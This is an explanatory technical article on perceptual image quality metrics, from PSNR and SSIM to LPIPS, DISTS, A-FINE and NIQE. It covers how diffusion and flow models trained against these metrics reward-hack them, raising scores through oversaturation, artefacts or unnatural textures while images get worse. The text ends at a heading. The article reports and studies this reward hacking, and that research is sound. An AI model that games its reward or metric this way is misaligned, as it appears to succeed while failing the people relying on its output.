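# Reward hacking of perceptual image quality metrics used as training signals

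## Image quality metrics, spatial frequency and reward hacking

An image quality metric is a formula or trained network that takes an image and returns a number for how good it looks to people. Engineers built such metrics to compare compression schemes, displays and restoration methods without hiring viewers for every test. A full-reference metric compares an image with a reference image of the same scene, which users normally assume is undistorted. A no-reference metric uses the image alone. Developers now also use both kinds of metric to train image models, with the score as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. A model can often raise this number without making better pictures, which researchers call reward hacking.

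### Spatial frequency

In a pattern of stripes that fade smoothly from light to dark and back, one light stripe and one dark stripe make a cycle. The pattern's spatial frequency is the number of cycles in a given distance. If a cycle is eight pixels wide, the frequency is 0.125 cycles per pixel. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate at every pixel, which gives 0.5 cycles per pixel.

What a viewer notices depends on how large the stripes appear to the eye, so vision scientists measure frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. (A degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.) Converting between the two units requires a viewing distance. A convenient choice is the design viewing distance in *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), the International Telecommunication Union's standard for tests with human viewers.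 At this distance, which is 3.2 picture heights for an ordinary high-definition screen, neighbouring pixels are a sixtieth of a degree apart, so the eight-pixel stripes have a frequency of 7.5 cycles per degree. At half the distance, their frequency is 3.75 cycles per degree.

That step forward changes how visible faint stripes are. The contrast sensitivity function describes how sensitive the eye is to faint patterns at each spatial frequency. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (Duanmu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that it peaks at around four cycles per degree and drops considerably on both sides. At the design distance, the peak corresponds to stripes that repeat every 15 pixels. The finest possible stripes are at 30 cycles per degree, where the eye is much less sensitive. A metric that takes only pixel values as input has no information about viewing distance, so its designers must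 either assume a distance or leave out the contrast sensitivity function.

The Fourier transform rewrites any image as a sum of striped patterns with different frequencies, orientations and strengths. Sorting those patterns by frequency splits the image into bands. A simpler way to get similar bands is to blur the image, subtract the blurred copy from the original, and keep the difference as the high-frequency band. Repeating this on the blurred copy gives the next band down, and adding all the bands to the last blurred copy restores the original. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges, hair, fabric and film grain. In photographs of natural scenes, most of the strength is in the low frequencies, so an image can lose nearly all its fine texture while its pixel values change little.

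Many full-reference metrics perform such a split explicitly. Their designers took the idea from the primary visual cortex. Duanmu and colleagues explain that many neurons there respond to particular locations, frequencies and orientations.

### Checking a metric against human ratings

Metrics are usually tested by how well they agree with people's ratings. Viewers rate a set of images, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rating of an image is its mean opinion score. ITU asks for at least 15 observers, sessions of at most half an hour, and a 95% confidence interval around every mean. The interval extends on each side of the mean by 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observers. With 15 observers and a standard deviation of 0.8, that is about 0.4 points, so a gap of 0.2 between two images means little. Ratings also shift with the range of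 images in the session, and ITU warns against treating most of them as absolute values.

Researchers then ask how well the metric's scores track the mean opinion scores. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only the two orderings:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

N is the number of images and $d_i$ is the difference between an image's rank under the metric and its rank under the human ratings. If a metric orders five images correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the squared differences sum to 2 and the result is 0.9. A perfect ordering gives 1 and a fully reversed one gives −1. Kendall correlation also compares order, by counting the pairs of images that both lists put in the same order.

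Pearson correlations from different papers are not always comparable. Duanmu and colleagues describe a procedure that passes the metric's scores through a fitted curve before computing the correlation, whereas *A Lightweight Global-Target Framework for Multi-Domain No-Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2026) computes it on raw predictions.

A single correlation coefficient also depends heavily on which images are in the test. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Granular*, drew two equal-sized subsets with different spreads of mean opinion scores from PIPAL, a collection of rated images. The ranking of two classic full-reference metrics, PSNR (pixel error on a logarithmic scale) and SSIM (similarity of local structure), reversed between the subsets. On a second collection, they found that the no-reference metric CLIP-IQA agreed better with human ratings on good images,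 while an older one, NIQE, did better on badly damaged ones. This matters for training because modern generators produce mostly decent images. A metric may have a high overall correlation because it separates very bad images from acceptable ones, which is of little use for training a model that already makes acceptable ones.

The rated samples are also small. According to Duanmu and colleagues, the largest rated collection held about 10,000 images in 2021, while an image with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Correlation with human ratings on those images measures how the metric behaves on pictures chosen in advance. Once the metric becomes a reward, it scores pictures that training has selected for scoring well, and no rating study has covered them.

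### Three ways for a metric to steer a model

Most of these models are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to real images and teaches a network to reverse the process. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, usually guided by a text prompt or a damaged input image. Flow matching models are similar, but they learn the direction from noise to image and typically need fewer steps. One common use is super-resolution, which produces a larger, more detailed image from a small or degraded one. The input no longer contains the lost detail, so the model has to generate new detail, and many different results fit the same input.

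The oldest way to use a metric in training is as a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. A developer shrinks a sharp photograph, has the model enlarge it, and compares the result with the original using a full-reference metric. Calculus then gives the direction to adjust each of the network's parameters to reduce the error. Because the original serves as the target, the model's output stays close to a real photograph, but only in the respects that the metric measures.

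Without a target, a developer can still train a generator to raise the score directly. This requires a differentiable metric, meaning one whose gradient, the change in score for a small change in each pixel, can be computed. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, carried the gradient back from the score to the finished image, and then through every denoising step to the generator's parameters. Versions that need less computation go back through only the last few steps. The approach reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning in the experiments covered by the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025). But the gradient shows exactly which pixel changes would raise the score, whether or not a person would notice them. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026),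 in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite a hypothesis from earlier work that direct access to the gradient makes such methods more prone to reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. The model generates several images, the metric scores each, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. A widespread version is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which came from work on language models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow matching models. These normally turn a given starting noise into one fixed image, so the team added randomness to the sampling steps to give the model alternatives to explore. For each prompt the model draws a group of G images, and each image receives an advantage:

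$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

$R_i$ is the reward of image i. Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to images with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 the same four advantages as rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A difference in an image metric that no viewer could detect therefore affects training as much as a large one. *GARDO* (2025) describes a variant that uses pairwise comparisons to avoid these illusory advantages but requires substantially more computation.

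To stop the model from drifting wherever the score leads, developers usually subtract a penalty:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model $\pi_\theta$ differs from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the probabilities it gives to outputs. It is zero when the two models are identical, and a larger β penalizes divergence more heavily.

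Liu and colleagues rewarded a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 for getting the number, colour and position of objects right. Accuracy rose from 63% to 95% both with and without the penalty. The average score from DeQA, a no-reference quality metric, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. Training took longer with the penalty. DeQA was a held-out metric, meaning it was used to evaluate the trained model but not to train it, though such a metric can also be wrong.

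### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the true objective as r\* and the proxy reward used in training as r̃. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs with high r̃ while r\* falls. For images, r\* is roughly how careful viewers would judge the picture, including its fidelity to the scene or input it is supposed to show.

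*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one way of behaving to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that when all randomised ways of behaving are open to a model, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. By that standard every useful image metric is hackable, though the theorem does not establish whether training will lead to such a switch. The paper also describes a typical course in which both rewards rise at first, then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

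*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting model's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the starting model's. This excludes a restoration model that improves, passes its best point and then loses half its gain. The broader definition includes that decline, and it suits image work better because the developer could have had a better model by stopping at the best point.

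The cause of reward hacking is also disputed. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that it comes from maximising expected reward, not from defects in the reward. A model trained only to maximise reward does best by producing only the few highest-scoring images, even if the scoring is sound. This is right about the loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on a preference model (a network trained on human choices to predict which generated image people will prefer) without the KL penalty, measured quality held up, but different random starting points gave nearly identical images. However, the paper uses "reward hacking" to mean this loss of variety. Its argument doesn't extend to high scores for flawed images, such as a person with three arms, because a perfect metric would not score those highly.

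### Three failures of the metric

When the individual pictures do get worse, the metric has failed in one of three ways, each of which needs a different fix.

A metric may miss defects that people see. Hong and colleagues trained the text-to-image model Janus-Pro on several rewards and found duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets under all of them. They assembled 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such an artefact. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 104 pairs, about the number expected by chance. The no-reference metric MANIQA did so in only 80, which is worse than chance and suggests that something in the flawed images raised its score. The set is small and the team selected it to expose this weakness, but a metric sensitive to these artefacts would have done far better.

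Training may instead produce images unlike those the metric was built for. For example, a metric fitted to photographs with blur, noise and compression damage will still score a restored photograph covered in a faint artificial weave that no camera or file format produces, but nobody has checked such scores against human judgments. *FinPercep-RM* (2025) reports that when CLIP-IQA served as the reward for super-resolution models, its own score improved while most other perceptual metrics clearly deteriorated. This result fits the pattern, but scores alone cannot rule out an ordinary blind spot as the explanation. A larger reward model does not remove the weakness, according to *GARDO*.

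In the remaining case, the metric works as designed on the kind of images it was designed for, but it rewards qualities people do not want. HPS, a preference model, gives high scores to vivid colour. When Hong and colleagues trained a version of Janus-Pro on it, the model produced striking backgrounds and over-saturated, unrealistic images. The model did what the reward encouraged, so the error was in treating people's choices between pairs of images as a complete measure of image quality.

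Researchers can often tell the three failures apart by when the bad scores appear. A blind spot shows up on ordinary flawed images before any training against the metric. A wrong preference is also present before that training, as a consistent bias towards one quality, and the human choices behind the metric may share it. If scores go wrong only on optimised images, the cause is probably that those images are unlike the metric's training data. One failure can also lead to another. If a metric favours strong colour, optimising against it for long enough produces colours unlike any in its training data. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) lists saturation, brightness, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness among the simple image statistics that reward hacking can drive to extremes.

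## Full-reference metrics and why they need a reference image

Older full-reference metrics compare the two images' pixel values or simple statistics of those values, while newer ones compare a neural network's responses to the two images. In the formulas below, x is the reference image and y is the image under test. Both are greyscale images with m pixels, and each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

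### Mean squared error and PSNR

$$\text{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-y_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR}(x,y)=10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}(x,y)}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between two images, so it is zero when they are identical. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the MSE in decibels, on a scale where higher is better. An MSE of 210 corresponds to 24.9 decibels, and halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels.

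Neither formula accounts for how the errors are arranged. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, showed this with a photograph of a boat altered in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. Brightening every pixel by about 14.5 levels gives that MSE, and the picture still looks good. The blurred and heavily compressed versions have the same MSE but have lost much of their detail.

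### SSIM and MS-SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, on the assumption that human vision is adapted to pick out the structure of a scene. SSIM compares small windows of the two images in three respects:

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1} \qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2} \qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

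The luminance term l compares the mean brightness μ of the two windows. It depends almost entirely on the relative change, in line with the finding that people notice a given change in brightness less against a bright background. The contrast term c compares the standard deviations σ. The structure term s is close to an ordinary correlation: it is high when light and dark pixels fall in the same places in both windows, and negative when they swap places. The small constants prevent division by numbers near zero. With the usual settings C₁ is 6.5, C₂ is 58.5 and C₃ is half of C₂, and the product of the three terms simplifies to

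$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

The window moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions.

Suppose a window of the reference has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Adding 14.5 to every pixel gives an MSE of 210 and an SSIM of 0.99. A blur that keeps the mean at 100, halves the standard deviation to 10 and has a covariance σ_xy of 145 with the reference also gives an MSE of 210, but its SSIM is 0.62. The boat pictures follow the same pattern, with an SSIM of 0.99 for the brightened version and 0.71 for the blurred one.

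A fixed window suits only some viewing distances. Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, in *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, therefore computed the contrast and structure terms at five scales. Scale 1 is the original image, and each later scale is a blurred copy at half the previous width and height. Luminance enters only at the coarsest scale:

$$\text{MS-SSIM}(x,y)=l_5^{\,0.1333}\prod_{j=1}^{5}(c_j\,s_j)^{w_j},\qquad w=(0.0448,\;0.2856,\;0.3001,\;0.2363,\;0.1333)$$

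The exponents in MS-SSIM come from the judgments of eight people, who looked at images with errors confined to a single scale and picked out those that seemed equally good. They viewed the images at 32 pixels per degree of vision, a little over half the number at the ITU's design distance. The designers called this calibration "still rather crude". If the product of contrast and structure halves at the finest scale, MS-SSIM drops by 3%. The same loss at the third scale lowers it by 19%.

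### LPIPS and DISTS

A network that has learned to recognise objects turns an image into feature maps, grids of numbers that record how strongly some pattern appears at each place. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger shapes. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that distances between feature maps match human judgments of similarity better than SSIM does. Their metric, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), is

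$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert\, w_l\odot\left(\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(x)-\hat f^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\right)\right\rVert_2^2$$

At each position (h, w) in layer l, the values from all the feature maps form a vector. LPIPS rescales this vector to unit length, which the hat indicates, and subtracts one image's vector from the other's. It then multiplies each entry of the difference by a learned weight $w_l$ and sums the squares. Finally, it averages these sums over the positions in each layer and adds up the layers to give a score, where zero means no difference.

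Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 judgments to fit the weights. For each one, a participant saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. People often disagree on such choices, so even a human judge scores only 0.739 for agreement with the others. On the same data, Eimon and Kalva report scores of 0.629 for PSNR, 0.641 for SSIM, 0.692 for LPIPS and 0.704 for PSIM, their recent full-reference metric.

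LPIPS still compares the images position by position, which causes trouble with textures. Two photographs of the same lawn look alike although no blade of grass is in the same place. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, took a patch of grass and compared it with a compressed copy and with a second patch from the same lawn. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all favoured the compressed copy, whereas people preferred the fresh grass. The team's own metric, DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), applies two SSIM-like terms to whole feature maps:

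$$\text{DISTS}(x,y)=1-\sum_{i,j}\left(\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}+\beta_{ij}\,\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}\right)$$

Here μ, σ² and σ_xy are the means, variances and covariance of feature map j in layer i over the entire image. The first fraction compares average responses, which capture what a texture looks like regardless of where its elements lie. The second compares the layout. All the weights α and β add up to 1. Ding and colleagues chose them both to match human quality ratings and to give a small distance between two patches of the same texture. On a set of ten textures with 15 versions each, the Spearman correlation with human rankings was 0.91 for DISTS, 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM.

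### Distance from a target

None of these formulas can be computed without x. A developer could supply some image as x, but the score would be only as meaningful as that choice. If the reference for a super-resolution model were its own blurry input, enlarged to the right size, the model would get a perfect score for returning that enlarged image.

Exchanging x and y also leaves each of these scores unchanged. A blurred photograph compared with a sharp reference gets the same SSIM as the sharp photograph compared with the blurred one. A high score therefore shows only that the two images are similar, and users who take it as a sign of quality are assuming that the reference is good. Duanmu and colleagues consider "similarity" or "fidelity" a more precise name than "quality" for what such metrics measure. The human data behind LPIPS have the same limit, since participants said which patch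 was closer to the original, not which looked better.

### What the reference does for training

When the developer has the original photograph, only an exact copy of it gets the best possible score. The mean squared error is zero only if every pixel of y equals the matching pixel of x, and SSIM is 1 only under the same condition. A model therefore cannot beat that score by adding garish colours or an artificial pattern.

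This protection depends on what the metric compares. Most metrics first convert each image into some internal representation, such as a set of feature maps, and measure the distance there. The conversion is injective if different images always have different representations. If it is not, two visibly different images can share a representation, and the metric gives both of them the perfect score. The literature on image quality calls such lossy conversions surjective. (In mathematics the word means that a mapping reaches every possible output, which some injective mappings also do.)

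A metric that compared only the average brightness of each two-by-two block of pixels could not distinguish a fine checkerboard from flat grey. A checkerboard block with the values 0, 200, 200 and 0 averages 100, and so does a grey block with 100 everywhere. If the reference is the checkerboard, the grey image is a perfect match, and a model trained on this metric could produce either image or a mixture of the two.

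Real metrics lose information in less obvious ways. GMSD compares the strength of edges, so it discards local brightness. Its final score is the standard deviation of the edge similarity across the image. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) points out that damage that is large but equally severe everywhere has a standard deviation of zero, which is a perfect score. Recognition networks also discard information when they set negative responses to zero, so that −3 and −7 become the same, and when they replace neighbouring values with a single summary. LPIPS also drops the overall strength of the response at each position when it rescales the lists to length one.

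Ding and colleagues dealt with this in DISTS by including the original pixels as an extra layer, with a minimum weight so that training could not switch it off. DISTS is then zero only when the two images that enter the network are identical. But they first shrank their images so that the shorter side had 256 pixels, and two large photographs that differ only in their finest detail can look the same after that.

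Sources disagree about whether LPIPS is injective. *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the injective metrics, while the DISTS paper notes that nothing in LPIPS's design enforces the property. The second description is safer, because when Ding and colleagues tried to rebuild a photograph from noise by optimizing the LPIPS score, they recovered most of the structure but visible artefacts remained.

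It can be useful for a metric to discard some information. People do not care exactly where each blade of grass is, so for many purposes a metric that ignored those positions would be more useful than one that heavily penalized changes in them. DISTS gives such changes a small but nonzero penalty. Designers have to decide which differences are safe to ignore, and a model trained on the metric will explore any that they ignored by mistake.

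### Why the best guess is a blur

Injectivity determines only which image gets the perfect score. A restoration model can rarely produce that image, because many originals could have produced the same input. The model outputs a single image, and training pushes it towards the one with the best average score across those possible originals.

Take a single pixel whose true value is either +1 or −1, with equal probability given the input. It might lie on a fine stripe whose exact position the small input image did not record. If the model guesses g, the expected squared error is

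$$\tfrac12(g-1)^2+\tfrac12(g+1)^2=g^2+1$$

Guessing 0 gives an error of 1. Guessing +1 or −1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages to 2. So the loss is lowest at 0, a middle grey that the original never contains. For the same reason, the loss over a whole region is lowest for the average of all the sharp images that fit the input, weighted by their probability. The edges in those images lie in slightly different places, so the average is blurry.

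SSIM has the same problem, even though it penalises blur more heavily. Suppose a window is equally likely to contain a striped pattern with a standard deviation of 20 or the same pattern with light and dark exchanged. Both have the same mean brightness. Flat grey scores 0.13 whichever pattern is correct. Outputting one of the patterns scores 1 if it is right and −0.86 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.07.

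Some losses avoid the grey compromise but fail differently. A loss that counts every wrong answer as equally bad favours the single most probable original, which eliminates anything rare or uncertain. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed both effects on noisy images whose originals were handwritten digits, except for about one in eleven that was blank. Minimising squared error gave smeared digits. Choosing the most probable original gave sharp digits when there was little noise, but as the noise increased, more of the results came out blank.

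The model finds the true optimum of its loss and the metric measures distance correctly, so none of this is an exploit. The fault is in the objective, which is to minimize expected distance when people want a sharp picture.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli proved that the conflict is not peculiar to squared error. Let X be the original image and Y the restored one. The model sees only a degraded version of X, and the degradation must be non-invertible, meaning that nobody could recover X from it without error. Distortion is the average of any full-reference measure Δ(X, Y) that is zero for identical images and never negative. Perceptual quality is the gap d between the probability distribution of natural images, $p_X$, and that of the model's outputs, $p_Y$. Their function gives the smallest gap that any model can achieve when its average distortion is at most D:

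$$P(D)=\min\; d(p_X,p_Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,Y)]\le D$$

By the theorem, P(D) never increases as D grows, and it is convex if d is convex in its second argument. Under this condition, pooling the outputs of two models never gives a larger gap than the weighted average of their separate gaps. KL divergence and total variation distance both satisfy the condition, and the latter determines how often an ideal observer could tell the outputs from real photographs. Convexity makes the tradeoff most severe at the two extremes. For example, when a model's distortion is nearly minimal, a small gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism.

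The first half of the theorem is a weak claim. As *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains, a stricter limit on distortion leaves fewer models to choose from, so the best remaining one can only be the same or worse. A curve that stayed at zero would satisfy the theorem, and there would then be no conflict. Two further results in Blau and Michaeli's paper limit that possibility. If only one estimator minimises the distortion, a metric may give realistic outputs in one setting, but they will stop being realistic under some arbitrarily small change in the mix of images and degradations. If several estimators tie for the minimum, at least one of them has the wrong distribution.

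The pixel that is +1 or −1 shows the conflict in numbers. Suppose the model picks one of these values at random with probability q and answers 0 otherwise. Its expected squared error is 1 + q. Its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1 − q, the share of answers that never occur in the original. No other strategy achieves a smaller distance at the same error, so P(D) = 2 − D for D between 1 and 2. As q rises from 0 to 1, an ideal observer goes from identifying every output as artificial to guessing at chance, but the expected squared error doubles.

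Blau and Michaeli proved that, in general, a model can reach perfect realism with no more than twice the minimum MSE, which lowers PSNR by at most about 3 decibels. It can do this by sampling at random from the originals that fit the input, in proportion to their probability, instead of averaging them.

They then plotted 16 super-resolution methods that enlarge images four times, using NIQE, a no-reference metric, as a proxy for perceptual quality and six full-reference measures as proxies for distortion. One corner of every plot was empty because no method combined very low distortion with a very good NIQE score. Near that corner, improving one score meant worsening the other. The pattern held even when distortion was measured as the distance between neural network features, although the trade-off tends to be milder for measures that capture image content.

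The theorem concerns the distribution of a model's outputs as a whole. A model that returned the same flawless landscape for every input would produce a good-looking image each time, but its output distribution would be very far from that of natural images. The theorem therefore does not prove that a better no-reference score always reduces fidelity. These plots provide empirical evidence for that link, but the evidence depends on how well NIQE measures realism. Later theory has kept the framework, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) adds the size of the compressed file as a third quantity in the tradeoff.

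Developers rarely use a full-reference loss alone. They add a second term for realism, such as one from a network that learns to distinguish the model's outputs from real photographs. The weight of this term determines where on the curve the model ends up. The term brings back sharp detail, but its optimum is not fixed by the reference image.

### When the output looks better than the reference

The discussion so far has assumed a perfect reference image, but real photographs contain noise, slight blur and lens defects, which modern restoration models can remove. Under SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS, a cleaner version of a noisy reference always scores worse than an exact copy. Training with squared error averages away noise that can't be predicted from the input, but an output still never gets a better score for looking better than its reference.

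Chen and colleagues converted a diffusion model into an image enhancer, ran it on 29,868 photographs and made six versions of each, deliberately varying the quality. In a study with 240 participants, at least three people compared each version with its reference. By majority vote, 42.5% of the versions looked better than the reference, 13.8% looked about the same and 42.7% looked worse, while the rest had no majority. These shares depend on the settings the team chose, so they do not estimate how often restoration models in general beat their references, but they do show that it is possible on a large scale.

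The team then checked how often various metrics ranked the images the same way people did. In a second test, people compared the outputs of ten super-resolution methods with one another and with the original photographs.

| Metric | Accuracy where the reference looks better (%) | Accuracy where the enhanced image looks better (%) | Accuracy on super-resolution outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 92.1 | 18.2 | 34.7 |
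| SSIM | 93.0 | 20.1 | 37.4 |
| MS-SSIM | 93.0 | 20.1 | 37.6 |
| LPIPS | 94.7 | 23.7 | 65.8 |
| DISTS | 94.8 | 21.4 | 72.4 |
| A-FINE | 82.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 |

When the enhanced images looked better than their references, the standard metrics did far worse than guessing. This is expected because the metrics measure distance from the reference, so any change that improves on a flawed reference worsens the score. LPIPS and DISTS barely outperform PSNR here, so better features do not solve the problem.

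An older metric, VIF, can in principle score an image higher than its reference. It estimates how much of the reference's information remains in the test image. Duanmu and colleagues report a score of 1.115 for a photograph with stretched contrast, compared with 1 for the untouched original. But increasing contrast is a very simple improvement, and on the enhanced images that people preferred, VIF was right only 20% of the time.

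Another approach is to judge the reference as well. *Degraded Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2021) considers images that suffer damage twice, with only the once-damaged version available for comparison. It uses a no-reference metric to estimate how good that version is, and combines the estimate with the measured distance between the two. A-FINE, the metric in the last row of the table, is Chen and colleagues' version of this idea:

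$$D(x,y)=F(x,y)+\lambda\,N(y),\qquad \lambda=e^{\,k\,(N(x)-N(y))}$$

Lower values are better throughout. F is a distance similar to DISTS, and N is a learned no-reference score for how natural a single image looks. The factor λ compares the naturalness of the two images. With k set to 1 for illustration, a natural reference with N(x) = −1 and a poor test image with N(y) = 1 give a λ of 0.14, so the distance from the reference dominates. If the scores are swapped, λ is 7.4 and the naturalness of the test image dominates. Unlike the other formulas in this section, this one changes when x and y are swapped.

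However, A-FINE is less accurate than DISTS where the reference really is better, with 82.3% against 94.8%. On the judgments behind LPIPS, which concern only similarity, Eimon and Kalva measured an agreement of 0.659 for A-FINE and 0.692 for LPIPS. Retraining existing metrics on the new data showed the same trade-off. A metric has little room to reward an improvement on the reference if its internal representation ties the best score firmly to the reference. DISTS improved only from 21.4% to 38.2% where the enhanced image looked better. TOPIQ, which has a lossy representation, rose from 22.1% to 78.6% in those cases but fell from 95.1% to 74.2% where the reference looked better.

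This matters more for a reward than for a test. Chen and colleagues measured A-FINE's accuracy on finished images, but its formula suggests a risk if a model trains against it. They limit F and N to between −2 and 2. With k = 1 and a reference at N(x) = 0, lowering N(y) from −1 to −2 changes the second term from −2.7 to −14.8, while even a complete loss of fidelity would raise F by only 4. The real k comes from training, and a smaller value would weaken the effect. Still, a model that learned to lower N(y) without making its images more natural would also reduce the influence of the reference, which might have revealed the problem.

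Whether a reference counts as imperfect also depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues asked which image looked better, and an enhancer can win that comparison by inventing plausible leaves or skin texture that the camera never recorded. This may be welcome in a holiday photograph, but in medical imaging, where Blau and Michaeli note that accuracy can matter more than appearance, a noisy reference is still the better record of what was there. When the reference is very poor, A-FINE's distance term can bias the score, a problem Chen and colleagues leave unsolved.

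## No-reference metrics and what they use in place of a reference

Without an original to compare against, a metric needs some other standard of what a good image is. NIQE uses the statistics of undistorted photographs, while BRISQUE, MUSIQ and MANIQA use human ratings. CLIP-IQA and LIQE measure how well an image matches phrases such as "good photo". Q-Align and DeQA use a vision-language model to choose a grade for the image.

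### Statistics of undistorted photographs

NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, starts by normalising each pixel against its surroundings:

$$\hat I(i,j)=\frac{I(i,j)-\mu(i,j)}{\sigma(i,j)+1}$$

Each pixel's brightness is normalised by subtracting the weighted mean brightness of the seven-by-seven window around it, then dividing by the window's weighted standard deviation plus 1. A pixel of 130 in a window with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 29 becomes 1. In undistorted photographs, the normalised values closely follow a bell curve centred on zero. *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain* (Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik, 2012) shows that blur gives this curve a sharper peak and white noise thins its tails.

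To measure such changes, NIQE fits a generalised Gaussian, a curve whose height at x is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{|x|}{\beta}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 2 this is the ordinary bell curve, and a smaller α gives a sharper peak. NIQE also multiplies each normalised value by the neighbouring value in each of four directions and fits a lopsided version of the curve to each set of products, because distortion disturbs the regular relation between adjacent pixels. The parameters of these five curves, measured at full size and half size, make up 36 features.

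The stand-in for the reference is a summary of these features in good photographs. For the public version, Mittal, Soundararajan and Bovik (2012), in *NIQE Software Release*, used 125 undistorted images, cut into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, and a threshold that kept only the sharper patches. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the patches' features. It consists of a vector ν₁ with the mean of every feature and a covariance matrix Σ₁ that records how the features vary together. NIQE fits another such Gaussian, with ν₂ and Σ₂, to the patches of the image under test. The score is the distance between the two, so a higher value means lower quality:

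$$D=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^{\top}\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

Suppose α were the only feature, with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 0.04 in the good photographs. A test image with a mean of 1.4 and the same variance would get a distance of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If its patches varied more, with a variance of 0.32, the distance would fall to 1.4, even though the mean was still 1.4.

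NIQE also misses some obvious changes. Adding the same amount to every pixel alters neither I − μ nor σ, so the score stays the same unless some pixels reach the maximum value. The calculation doesn't use colour. *A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* (Zhang, Zhang and Bovik, 2015) therefore added features for colour, edges and responses at several spatial frequencies. The resulting metric, IL-NIQE, still gave unsatisfactory results on changes in average brightness, contrast and colour saturation, as did all its competitors. Its standard comes from 90 photographs that at least five of seven students considered very good, out of 400 that volunteers collected from the internet. IL-NIQE therefore depends on a few people's judgement of which pictures are good, although it needs no ratings of damaged images.

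### Human ratings

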